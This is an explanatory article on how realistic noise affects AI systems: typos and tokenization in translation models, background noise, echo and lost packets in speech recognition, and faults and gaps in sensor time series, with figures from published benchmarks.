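The paper describes MulTypo's effect as generally lying between those of the real edits and the layout-blind typos, but in its own figures MulTypo was the mildest of the three in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and typo rate. The real edits did more damage than the layout-blind typos in seven combinations and less in eight.

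Testing a model with random letters can therefore overstate or understate the harm from real errors. It exaggerates the harm from mistyped keys, especially in mathematics, so someone who relied on it might reject a model that would cope well with ordinary typing. But real text also contains other kinds of errors, which can be more harmful than random letters. For example, some edits in WikiTypos replace a word with one of a different meaning, which no keyboard model would do.

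### How one wrong letter changes several tokens

Most language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters. A one-letter typo can therefore change a model's input substantially. A common word such as "keyboard" may be a single token, but "keybosrd" isn't in the vocabulary, so the model might receive "key", "bos" and "rd" instead. Each token has its own learned vector, and the vectors for "bos" and "rd" have no built-in similarity to the vector for "keyboard".

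In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) measured how typing errors affect token counts by putting one neighbouring-key error in every word. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the average English word grew from 1.24 tokens to 2.23. This 80% increase makes the text slower to process, even though it has no more characters than before. Even deleting letters increased the number of tokens.

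Zeroing a word's vector can't imitate a typo, because zeroing leaves the number of vectors unchanged, while a typo adds tokens that are valid parts of other words.

Smaller tokens limit the damage from a typing error. GPT-3.5 averages 4.17 tokens per word in Korean, so a wrong key leaves more of the sequence intact. With an error in every word, the overlap between its clean and damaged token sequences was 63 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 34 for a small translation model that uses 1.75 tokens per word. Peters and Martins didn't find the same pattern in other languages. Some models avoid the problem by reading individual characters or bytes, but they are slower, and the evidence that they are more robust is mixed.

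### Early tests on machine translation

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017), the most influential early study of how typos affect neural networks, tested models that read characters. It added several kinds of errors to transcripts of TED talks and had the models translate them into English. It scored the translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The French-to-English model scored 42.5 on clean text, 8.3 with a keyboard typo in every word and 17.4 with natural errors.

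In the French test, keyboard typos lowered the BLEU score more than natural errors did, but they also affected more words. Typos in every word lowered the score by 34.2 points. The natural errors came from a table of misspellings found in Wikipedia's edit history, which had entries for only 41% of the words. The rest stayed correct, and the score fell by 25.1 points. For each percentage point of damaged words, the score fell by 0.34 points with keyboard typos and 0.61 points with natural errors. This doesn't prove that natural errors are worse, because the score can't fall below zero and has little room to fall further once most words are wrong. A fair comparison would put keyboard typos in the same 41% of words.

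The natural errors also differed in kind, since many were probably mistakes in spelling or grammar rather than slips on the keyboard. In the French collection, most involved accents, verb endings or words that sound alike, such as *et* and *est*. Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German errors and found that 34% came from spelling a word as it sounds ("Tud" for "Tut") and 32% from missing letters.

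### Training on synthetic typos

Belinkov and Bisk found that adding errors to a model's training text helped only with the kinds of error that were added. The table gives BLEU scores for French.

| Training text | Clean test | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors | 37.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

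Training on keyboard typos almost eliminated their effect but did not help with natural errors. The models trained on natural errors had an advantage on the natural-error test because the training and test errors came from the same table of misspellings.

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) replied with the opposite conclusion in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of the training words clean and gave the rest a random deletion, insertion, replacement or swap, in equal shares. They drew new errors for each pass through the text and trained the model without any of the natural errors used in the test.

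With as many natural errors as the table could supply, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the errors. The French and Czech systems recovered 28% and 21% of their losses. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. The benefit was small when errors were rare, at only 0.2 points with 2.4% of German words misspelled.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the types of error used in training. Belinkov and Bisk trained on replaced and rearranged letters, but not on deletions or insertions, which change a word's length and the distances between its letters. In the German test, training on deletions alone raised the score by 4.9 points, while training on replacements alone lowered it by 0.5. Removing deletions from the full mix of errors lowered the score by 8.4 points. This fits the earlier finding that a third of the German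 errors were missing letters. The two studies also differed in their networks and in how much of the training text they damaged, so the type of error may not fully explain the disagreement.

This recipe used random letters, without regard to keyboard layout. Training typos apparently don't have to look human, as long as they include the kinds of change that will appear in the model's input. But the recipe made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where the score went from 21.1 to 20.6 in one direction and from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other. The posts contain slang, emoticons and abbreviations such as *catho* for *catholique*, but relatively few misspellings.

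Later models became much more robust without such training. Peters and Martins compared four translation systems by COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. All four scored between 87.7 and 88.8 when translating clean text from English into French. The last column shows how many points each would lose if every word contained a wrong keystroke, estimated from tests at several error rates.

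| Model | Tokens per word, clean | Tokens per word, with typos | COMET points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (trained for one language pair) | 1.25 | 2.71 | 73 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 1.40 | 2.20 | 25 |
| Tower (general language model adapted for translation) | 1.42 | 2.47 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 8 |

Typos broke words into nearly the same number of pieces for NLLB and GPT-3.5, yet NLLB's performance fell three times as much. Fragmented tokens make a typo harder to read, but a model can evidently learn to handle them. Size and the number of languages don't fully account for the differences either. In a similar test with swapped letters, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB held up almost as well as the 3.3-billion-parameter version in the table. M2M, a multilingual system with 1.2 billion parameters, did nearly as badly as OPUS.

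## Noise, echo and lost packets in speech and audio

Sounds from different sources add together in the air, so additive noise is a better model for audio than for text or blurred photographs. But real background noise is rarely white. Rooms also add echoes, people speak differently in noisy places, and phones and networks distort or lose parts of the sound.

### The room-and-noise model

The standard simulation starts with clean speech x and computes

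y = h * x + g·n,

where n is a recording of background noise, g sets its volume, and h is the room's impulse response. The impulse response is what a microphone would record if someone made a very short click where the speaker stands: first the click itself, then fainter reflections from the walls and furniture. The asterisk stands for convolution, as in blur: every sample of the speech sets off its own copy of the click's pattern, and the copies add up.

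Engineers either measure h in a real room or simulate it from the room's dimensions. In *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, Ko, Peddinti and colleagues use such simulations for training because collecting real recordings is expensive.

The severity level is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). If P_s is the average squared value of h * x and P_n is that of n, scaling the noise by g multiplies its power by g², so

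SNR = 10 log₁₀(P_s ÷ (g² P_n)).

Solving for g gives

g = √(P_s ÷ (P_n × 10^(SNR/10))).

Suppose the speech has a power of 0.01 and the noise 0.0025. Without scaling, the speech is four times as powerful as the noise, a ratio of 6 dB. At 5 dB, the speech would be 10^0.5 = 3.16 times as powerful, so g = √(0.01 ÷ (0.0025 × 3.16)) = 1.12, and the program raises the noise's amplitude by 12%. At 0 dB, where speech and noise are equally powerful, g would be 2.

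Pauses make this calculation understate the ratio during speech. If the speaker is silent for half the recording, P_s is half the power of the speech itself, so the true ratio is 3 dB higher than the stated figure. Turning up the noise can also be unrealistic, because a quiet street played loudly doesn't sound like a busy one. *Spectral feature mapping with mimic loss for robust speech recognition* (2018) describes how the organisers of the CHiME-2 challenge avoided scaling by recording noise in a family living room and picking excerpts that already gave the ratios they wanted, from −6 to 9 dB.

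### Why equal ratios do unequal damage

Unlike speech, white noise has the same power at every frequency. Suppose a recording covers frequencies up to 8 kHz, and 80% of the speaker's power lies below 1 kHz. White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB has only an eighth of its power below 1 kHz, so the speech is about 8 dB stronger than the noise there and about 6 dB weaker above 1 kHz. The vowels stay fairly clear, while faint, high-pitched consonants such as *s* and *f* disappear.

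A competing voice at 0 dB has its power at roughly the same frequencies as the speaker's, so it interferes with vowels as well as consonants. Its pauses leave moments when the speaker is easy to hear. The greater difficulty is that it contains words, which a recogniser may transcribe perfectly even though they came from the wrong person. Babble, the sound of many voices at once, fills the pauses but contains few intelligible words.

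*WildSpeech-Bench* (2025) found that natural noise and human voices both made speech models' answers worse, and that voices had a particularly strong effect. White noise can be relatively harmless. *AudioJudge* (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio to compare spoken answers and added white noise at 1 dB. With the noise added, the model repeated 85% of its "chosen" verdicts, 93% of its "not chosen" verdicts and 73% of its ties.

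White noise is also a poor substitute for real noise in training. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) trained two speech models on 50 hours of speech with various kinds of noise. Gaussian noise prepared them poorly for real environments. Pink noise, which is stronger at low frequencies, worked better, but not as well as recordings from 12 real environments.

### Why echo is not additive noise

An echo is a delayed copy of the speech, so it depends on what the speaker has just said. If she raises her voice by 6 dB, her speech gains 6 dB over the noise of a fan, but her echoes also become 6 dB louder.

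Engineers describe a room by its reverberation time, RT60, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. In a tenth of a second, an echo fades by 15 dB if RT60 is 0.4 seconds, but by less than 4 dB if RT60 is 1.6 seconds, as in a large hall. In speech, a *t* might come a tenth of a second after a vowel stops and be 12 dB quieter than the vowel. If the echo starts out about as loud as the vowel, the *t* is 3 dB louder than the remaining echo in the first room and 8 dB quieter in the second.

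The signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure this damage, because P_s is the power of h * x, which includes the echo as part of the speech. A recording from a cathedral can have a ratio of 40 dB and still be hard to follow. Software that measures the noise in pauses and subtracts it won't remove the echo, because the echo changes with every syllable.

### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, the speech stays the same whatever the noise. But people in noisy places speak louder, more slowly and at a higher pitch, with more of their vocal power at high frequencies. This is called the Lombard effect, after the French doctor Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911. Adding loud noise to calm speech therefore creates a combination that rarely occurs in real life. It isn't obvious which way this biases a test, because raised voices stand out better from the noise, but a recogniser trained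 on calm speech may recognise them less accurately.

People don't always raise their voices in noisy places. Barker, Marxer and colleagues (2015), in *The third 'CHiME' Speech Separation and Recognition Challenge*, report that people reading aloud on a bus tended to speak more quietly to avoid being overheard or disturbing other passengers.

Distance affects both terms of the formula. Each doubling of the distance to the microphone weakens the direct sound by about 6 dB, while the echo and background noise stay roughly constant throughout the room. Moving from half a metre to four metres therefore weakens the direct sound by 18 dB. The formula can represent this if h matches the distance and g reflects the true loudness of the noise. But many programs could draw the impulse response and the signal-to-noise ratio independently, which produces speech from across a room with no more noise than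 a microphone at the speaker's lips would pick up.

Other damage happens after the speech and noise have mixed. When a sound is too loud for the microphone, clipping flattens the peaks of the wave and creates new frequencies. Traditional telephone codecs, which compress the sound for transmission, take only 8,000 samples per second, so they discard everything above 4 kHz, including much of the difference between *s* and *f*.

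Noise suppression can remove faint speech along with the noise, so a recording may sound cleaner but be harder to transcribe. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024) examines how errors from such software affect recognition. Apps can also lose speech when they discard audio they class as silence. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, on whispered dictation. Its word error rate rose from 10.1% to 51.4% when a speech detector first removed supposedly silent audio.

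In a multimodal system, these faults can also cause errors in the transcribed text. *OpenVNA* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a toolkit for adding noise to videos of people speaking, includes the transcription errors that its audio noise causes.

### Lost packets and the Gilbert-Elliott model

Internet calls divide speech into packets, often of 20 milliseconds each. When the network is congested or a phone moves out of range, the call tends to lose several packets in a row. The Gilbert-Elliott model represents these losses with two states, good and bad. In the simplest version, every packet arrives in the good state and none arrive in the bad one.

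Suppose the chance of moving from good to bad is 2% after each packet, and the chance of moving back is 18%. In the long run, the connection must enter the bad state as often as it leaves. If b is the share of packets sent in the bad state, then

(1 − b) × 0.02 = b × 0.18,

so b = 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10%. Each visit to the bad state lasts 1 ÷ 0.18 packets on average, or 5.6. If the network instead lost each packet independently with a probability of 10%, the average run of losses would be 1 ÷ 0.9, or 1.1 packets.

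| With 20-millisecond packets | Independent loss | Gilbert-Elliott model |
|---|---|---|
| Packets lost | 10% | 10% |
| Average gap | 22 ms | 111 ms |
| Gaps per minute | 270 | 54 |
| Gaps of at least 200 ms | 1 in a billion | 17% |

Many consonants last less than 100 milliseconds. A gap of 22 milliseconds usually leaves part of each sound intact, and software can fill it by extending the sound on either side. A gap of 111 milliseconds can remove the start of "seat" and leave "eat", and a longer one may remove a whole short word. Bursts of lost packets affect fewer words than independent losses but damage each one more, so their relative effect on the word error rate depends on how well the software repairs short gaps. A test with independent losses mainly measures that repair and almost never includes a missing word.

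The fuller version of the model allows some losses in the good state and some successful deliveries in the bad one. *A Neural Vocoder Based Packet Loss Concealment Algorithm* (2022) uses this version and measures burstiness by

λ = 1 − (α + β),

where α and β are the chances of entering and leaving the bad state. In the example above, λ is 0.8. When λ is zero, the losses are independent.

With some settings, the model produces independent losses instead of bursts. *BS-PLCNet 2* (2024), which trains a network to fill gaps in speech, lists a setting with a 10% chance of entering the bad state and a 90% chance of leaving it. The chance of losing a packet is then 10% whether or not the previous one arrived.

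The chance of entering the bad state is also easy to confuse with the overall loss rate. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) describes a network emulator that used the "loss rate" as the chance of entering the bad state. With that rate at 1% and a 35% chance of leaving the bad state, the model's expected loss was 2.78%. To lose 1% of packets in bursts of the same length, the chance of entering the bad state should have been 0.35%. Earlier versions of the emulator omitted the chance of leaving the bad state and produced independent losses.

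*Improving Conversation Quality for VoIP Through Block Erasure Coding* (2019) points out that a call's packets may be far apart compared with the bursts of loss on a link. If a burst lasts 5 milliseconds and the call sends a packet every 20 milliseconds, the burst can hit at most one packet. Mobile connections may need a more complex model. According to *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013), researchers commonly model fading signals on these connections with more than two states, which allows a wider variety of burst lengths.

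### What the CHiME challenges found

For years, researchers tested recognisers on artificial mixtures without checking whether the results matched those on real noisy speech. Barker and colleagues designed the CHiME-3 challenge of 2015 partly to compare the two. Twelve people read newspaper sentences to a six-microphone tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas and at street junctions. The test set had 1,320 of these recordings, from four of the speakers.

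Each real recording had a simulated version. To make it, the same four people also read the sentences in a soundproof booth. The organisers estimated the speech in the real recording, with help from a headset microphone, and subtracted that speech to leave the background noise. They then mixed this noise with the booth speech at the real recording's signal-to-noise ratio. The table shows word error rates for a neural-network recogniser that used one microphone and was trained on both real and simulated recordings.

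| Location | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 51.8% | 20.6% |
| Café | 34.7% | 23.8% |
| Pedestrian area | 27.2% | 21.7% |
| Street junction | 20.1% | 19.9% |
| Average | 33.4% | 21.5% |

On a separate development set with four other speakers, the averages were much closer, at 16.1% for real recordings and 14.3% for simulated ones. Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, attribute most of the test set's gap to the speakers. The test speakers were less intelligible in noisy places than in the booth, while the development speakers were about equally intelligible in both. The simulated recordings had realistic noise but did not reproduce the test speakers' drop in intelligibility.

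It also had the wrong echoes. The organisers couldn't estimate the real impulse responses accurately, so they simulated only the direct sound, with a delay for each microphone. This mattered for beamforming, which combines several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction. Vincent and colleagues give these error rates for the development set:

| Method | Real recordings | Simulated recordings |
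|---|---|---|
| One microphone | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| MVDR beamforming | 18.2% | 10.8% |
| Delay-and-sum beamforming | 12.4% | 14.5% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7% | 12.5% |

MVDR keeps sound from one exact direction and suppresses other sound as much as possible. Reflections change the speaker's apparent direction, so in a real recording MVDR cancels some of the speech. MVDR was the best of the three methods on simulated recordings and the worst on real ones. Delay-and-sum, which lines up the microphones' signals and adds them, tolerates small errors in direction.

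Barker and colleagues also compared 26 complete systems. The winner had error rates of 4.5% on simulated recordings and 5.8% on real ones. Another system had error rates of 6.9% on simulated recordings and 23.1% on real ones. Among the many systems with error rates between 6% and 10% on simulated recordings, there was no significant correlation between simulated and real error rates.

Simulated recordings were more useful for training. Vincent and colleagues cite a team that trained one of its models without real recordings, which raised the error rate on real speech by only 3% to 4% relative to its previous value. Improvements to the recogniser also had similar effects on real and simulated speech. Replacing a simple neural network with a more elaborate one removed 20% of the errors on real test recordings and 23% on simulated ones.

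Better impulse responses can close much of the gap between simulated and real speech. *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017) compared the two in an apartment where echo was the main problem. Four people read 272 sentences there and repeated them in a studio, and the researchers measured an impulse response everywhere a speaker had stood. With one distant microphone, a basic recogniser had an error rate of 62.2% on real speech and 64.7% on simulated speech. A better recogniser's error rates were 39.8% and 41.1%. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017), a thesis with the same comparison, notes that the remaining difference is partly because people never say a sentence the same way twice. But the apartment wasn't noisy, so the speakers had little reason to change their voices.

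The gap between results on real and simulated recordings has varied since. *Deep Speech 2* (2015) found that its recogniser trailed human listeners by more on the real recordings in CHiME-3 than on the simulated ones. The CHiME-4 challenge reused the recordings with fewer microphones, and a single-microphone system in *Scenario Aware Speech Recognition* (2021) had almost the same error rate on both kinds, 11.7% on real and 12.0% on simulated. But a system with beamforming in *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) had an error rate of 14.0% on real recordings and 9.7% on simulated ones.

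### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) applies 114 perturbations to recordings of audiobooks and TED talks. The perturbations include real background noise at 10 to 40 dB, white noise, echoes, changes of speed and pitch, and adversarial attacks. The benchmark also includes real recordings of accented speech, meetings and dinner parties.

Their main score for ordinary damage divides the increase in word error rate by an estimate of how much the sound quality fell, so the results are not percentages. Lower scores are better.

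| Condition | Whisper large-v2 | Canary 1B | Wav2Vec 2.0 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 3.1 | 4.4 | 19.0 |
| White noise | 2.9 | 2.7 | 26.0 |
| Echo and room acoustics | 4.5 | 15.3 | 37.3 |
| Accents | 11.2 | 13.9 | 60.6 |
| Conversations, near microphone | 34.9 | 36.7 | 79.9 |
| Conversations, far microphone | 40.9 | 45.7 | 77.3 |

Nvidia's Canary led a popular leaderboard of speech recognisers at the time, and Whisper ranked tenth. But Whisper performed best on average on audio with ordinary damage, largely because it handled echo and special effects better. Larger models were generally more robust, while the amount of training data mattered only slightly.

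Background noise seems to do little harm in these results, partly because 10 dB is fairly mild compared with the average signal-to-noise ratio of about 5 dB in CHiME-3. Conversations were much harder, but distance explains only a small part of the difference, since Whisper's score was already 34.9 with a nearby microphone. Shah and colleagues compared dinner party recordings, in which people interrupt one another and leave sentences unfinished, with professionally read audiobooks. The score therefore combines the effects of noise, distance and a different way of speaking.

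### Which conditions still cause errors

Speech recognisers now cope well with moderate, steady noise. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which introduces models for more than 1,600 languages, compared error rates with the estimated noise in each recording. Errors rose in roughly the noisiest 5% of recordings and were almost flat across the rest. In tests of 11 live dictation systems in October and November 2026, Mansoor and colleagues found error rates of 2.5% to 11.4% with a fan running nearby. Every system did better than it had in a quiet room. The two tests used different messages, so this doesn't show that the fan improved accuracy, but it evidently wasn't a serious obstacle.

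Audio language models, which transcribe speech and also answer questions about sound, vary more. *AHELM* (2025) reports word error rates on noisy speech from 3.9% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 82.2% for an early preview of GPT-4o Audio. The worst scores may be partly due to models not following the instruction to transcribe. Systems that first transcribed the speech with a dedicated recogniser took three of the top five places.

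Babble remains a problem for some of these models. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared models that process sound directly with pipelines in which Whisper transcribes the speech and a language model reads the text. On a sentiment test, a Gemini model's accuracy fell from 90.4% on clean speech to 80.2% with babble at 0 dB, while a Whisper pipeline lost only 2.6 points. Gemini went from 2 points ahead of the pipeline to 5.6 points behind. Newer benchmarks such as *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) and *RSA-Bench* (2026) therefore use crowds, music, overlapping speakers or several sounds at once instead of a single steady noise.

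Echo, distance and clipping still cause substantial errors in speech recognition. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven recognisers on real speech in four languages with simulated damage. The table shows their average word error rates in English.

| Condition | Read speech | Conversational speech |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 4.1% | 19.9% |
| Echo (RT60 of 0.4 to 1.6 s) | 9.5% | 31.9% |
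| Distant microphone (4 to 16 m) | 15.8% | 26.0% |
| Landline codec (G.711) | 10.4% | 20.5% |
| Mobile codec (GSM) | 5.2% | 22.9% |
| Clipping | 15.6% | 30.6% |
| Short bursts of noise between words | 6.7% | 87.6% |

Undamaged conversation caused more errors than read speech with any of this damage, even though some of the settings are harsh. Few people dictate from 16 metres away, and the clipping flattened the largest 40% of the wave's values.

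The short bursts of noise had the most surprising effect. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five stretches of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, without covering any speech. They chose this test because earlier work had linked long stretches without speech to hallucination, in which a recogniser writes words that nobody said. In conversational Japanese and Korean, the average character error rate was about 140%, which is possible only if the recognisers added a great deal of text. Because this is an average, a few recognisers that invented long passages could account for much of the increase. The error rate for read speech barely rose, and it isn't clear why the two kinds of speech differed.

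Testing speech recognition on whispers exposes a weakness that adding noise to ordinary speech would not. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom's dictation system and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had similar error rates in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. When the same speaker whispered, the rates rose to 34.7% and 8.8%, and Zoom's system left out 28% of the words. That test used only 16 messages from one person, but the pattern also appeared in recordings of 107 people. Four of the systems, including Zoom's, left out 7% to 31% of the whispered words, while six others left out less than 2%.

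## Gaps and faults in sensor time series

A lost audio packet removes a few hundredths of a second of speech, but a wrist sensor can stop recording for a whole night. An ageing thermometer can report wrong temperatures for months without leaving any gap. Noise models for sensor data therefore need to cover wrong readings as well as missing ones.

### Wrong readings

In the table, x(t) is the true value at time t.

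| Fault | Reported value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | x(t) + b | A scale that nobody set to zero adds 2 kg to every weight |
| Drift | x(t) + rt | A gas sensor ages and reads slightly higher each week |
| Stuck value | x(t₀), the last reading before the fault | A clogged pressure sensor repeats one number |
| Spike | x(t) plus a large error at isolated moments | A loose wire briefly loses contact |
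| Saturation | x(t) or the sensor's maximum, whichever is smaller | A motion sensor records a hard fall as a mild one |
| Clock error | x(t + d), where the clock's lag d may grow | A data logger's clock runs slow |

The same fault pattern can have several causes, so *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* classifies faults only by the values a sensor produces. According to *CAFD*, a stuck value can result from faulty hardware, communication problems, a weak battery or clipping, while drift comes mainly from poor calibration.

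Independent Gaussian noise doesn't imitate these faults well. If a thermometer drifts upward by 0.01°C a day, its ordinary random errors hide the drift at first, but after a year the drift reaches 3.65°C. Averaging a month of readings doesn't remove it. Engineers can't distinguish drift from real warming using the readings alone, so they have to recalibrate the sensor or compare it with another one.

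*Current Status and Prospects of Research on Sensor Fault Diagnosis* describes stuck values as easy to identify, which is true when the signal always varies, as a heartbeat does in a living person. They are harder to identify when correct readings can stay constant. For example, a cellar thermometer that rounds to whole degrees may correctly show the same number all night.

Spikes are brief but can cause large errors. One spike of 500 raises the average of 100 readings by 5, though it barely moves the median. *Framework for the Simulation of Sensor Networks* gives every sensor a 5% chance of a spike at each time step, in addition to drift and normally distributed noise. It cites evidence that outliers affect the calibration of such networks more than the average quality of the data does.

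A clock error attaches the wrong times to correct values. A clock that runs slow by 50 parts per million loses 4.3 seconds a day, so after one day a heart recording is several beats out of step with one from an accurate device. *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* lists delays, offsets and stuck values as the three types of sensor error in industrial data, but covers only drift and stuck values.

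### Missing readings

*A Quality Control Methodology for Heterogeneous Vehicular Data Streams* lists network errors, bad connections and low batteries among the causes of missing sensor data. Each tends to leave a different kind of gap. A flat battery stops every sensor in a device until someone recharges it. A loose strap may interrupt the pulse sensor for a few seconds while the motion sensor keeps working. If the network fails, some devices store their readings and send them later, which fills the gap.

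Taking a device off doesn't always leave a gap. A watch on a bedside table can keep recording motion data, and its stillness may look like sleep.

Poor contact seems to be the main problem in medical wearables. *PulseImpute* (Xu, Moreno and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that trouble attaching the sensor accounts for about 85% of missing data.

### Why the shape of a gap matters

Filling gaps with estimates is called imputation. The simplest useful method, linear interpolation, draws a straight line between the readings on either side of the gap.

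Take a sine wave that swings between −1 and 1 and repeats every 20 samples. If only the sample at the peak is missing, its two neighbours are both 0.95, so linear interpolation gives 0.95 instead of 1, an error of 0.05. If all nine samples between two zero crossings are missing, the readings on either side are both zero, so interpolation gives a flat line and the error at the peak is 1.0.

For a gap of n samples centred on the peak, where n is odd, the error at the peak is

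1 − cos(π(n + 1) ÷ 20).

This gives an error of 0.19 for three missing samples and 0.41 for five. With 19 missing, interpolation joins one trough to the next and the error is 2.0, which is worse than filling the gap with zeros.

Gaps that remove the same share of a recording can lead to very different errors when filled by linear interpolation. In a 180-sample recording of nine full sine cycles, losing the nine peaks and losing one nine-sample half-wave both remove 5% of the data. The mean squared error over the missing samples is 0.0024 for the peaks and 0.556 for the half-wave, about 230 times as large.

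The effect of a gap depends on its length compared with how fast the signal changes. A three-second gap in a heart recording can omit three or four beats, while the same gap in a skin temperature recording loses almost no information.

### Points, blocks and blackouts

Studies of missing sensor data mostly use three patterns:

- Scattered points: single readings disappear here and there.
- Contiguous blocks: a channel, meaning one stream of readings, loses a run of consecutive values while other channels may continue.
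- Blackouts: all channels stop at the same time.

Blackouts are the hardest gaps to fill because no other channel has readings during the gap, so estimates must rely on readings from before and after it. When only one channel drops out, it can be estimated from another. If the two have a correlation of 0.9, the best linear estimate leaves 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the missing channel's variance unexplained, however long the gap lasts.

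*ImputeGAP* (Nater and Khayati, 2025) presents software that can create these patterns. The software can remove one block from each series, covering 1% to 80% of its length, and place the blocks at separate times, at overlapping times or as a blackout. It can also remove several blocks per series. The paper doesn't rank imputation methods.

Realistic gap lengths are harder to choose than realistic positions. *PulseImpute* uses a field study of 169 people with wearable heart monitors, in which 69% of gaps lasted 3 to 9 seconds and 2% lasted more than a minute. The simple two-state burst model used for lost packets can't produce both figures. If 2% of its gaps last more than a minute, only about 27% last 3 to 9 seconds.

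*The Stationarity Bias* (2026) simulates gaps with an algorithm that decides at random, for each hour of a recording, whether a gap starts. The probability depends on the time of day. Some gaps last for a single reading, and the others get a random length from one mixture of distributions by day and another by night. This can imitate habits such as charging a device at bedtime, but the gaps don't depend on the readings themselves.

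### When the gaps carry information

In hospitals, a missing value often means that nobody thought a test was necessary. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* suggests this may be the most common reason for missing data, since doctors skip many measurements they expect to be normal. Statisticians call such gaps informative, because the absence of a value is evidence about the value or the patient.

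Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured the effect in the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with a severe disease that constantly threatened their life (class 4 on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). Researchers who keep only patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker patients.

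The timing of a test also carries information. Hospitals routinely take blood early in the morning so results are ready for the doctors' rounds, and a test at another hour often means someone was worried. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the time of day at which a doctor orders a test predicts death, sometimes better than the result does. It also describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to biology but that came partly from more frequent sampling of the sicker patients.

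*Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* points out that milder cases may instead have more complete records, because some critically ill patients can't undergo certain tests.

A model can learn from gaps in the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are seriously ill, and doctors order a blood test for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Of the 170 tested patients, 47% are seriously ill, compared with 2.4% of the 830 untested ones. A model can therefore use whether a patient was tested to predict serious illness, even without using the test results.

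Filling the gaps with the average result would be badly wrong here because it would make mostly healthy people look unwell. If the result averages 4 in seriously ill patients and 1 in the others, tested patients average 2.4, while the untested patients would have averaged 1.1.

Learning from gaps is useful as long as doctors keep ordering tests in the same way. If the hospital starts testing everyone on admission, a model that relies only on whether a test took place will give every patient a 47% risk, although only 10% are seriously ill. Developers need to know how much a model depends on the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* fills in missing blood values before making predictions, but some information about which values were missing still reaches its prediction model. The study includes control analyses to measure how much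 this information contributes to the predictions.

### PulseImpute and masks from real devices

For *PulseImpute*, Xu and colleagues copied real gaps, much as Goodman and colleagues later did with a smartwatch. The field study of heart monitors supplied 102,201 masks, each marking the missing moments in a five-minute recording. Xu and colleagues applied these masks to 440,953 complete hospital electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. They did the same for optical pulse recordings, using 425 masks from another wearable dataset in which they had marked low-quality beats as missing.

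They then tested ten imputation methods, measuring the squared error of the filled-in signal and comparing the heartbeats a detection program found in it with the true beats.

| Method | Squared error, ECG | Heartbeat F1, ECG | Heartbeat F1, optical pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value | 0.0278 | 0.01 | No beats found |
| Linear interpolation | 0.0467 | 0.01 | No beats found |
| BRITS (recurrent neural network) | 0.0445 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
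| DeepMVI (transformer) | 0.0276 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| New transformer by Xu and colleagues | 0.0194 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

BRITS and DeepMVI had done well on earlier benchmarks, but here they filled long gaps with nearly flat lines. The new transformer compares similarly shaped stretches of signal, even when they are far apart, so it can reuse the shape of earlier heartbeats. It also performed poorly in the middle of long gaps, and no method could fill gaps of up to a minute.

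Linear interpolation did worse than filling gaps with the average because, in a long gap, the readings at the two ends are unrelated to most of the readings between them. If the signal has variance v, filling with the average gives an expected squared error of v. At a fraction w of the way across the gap, interpolation adds the variance of its own estimate, v(w² + (1 − w)²), which averages 2v/3 over the gap and brings the total to 1.67v. For ECGs, the measured ratio of interpolation error to average-filling error was 0.0467 ÷ 0.0278, or 1.68.

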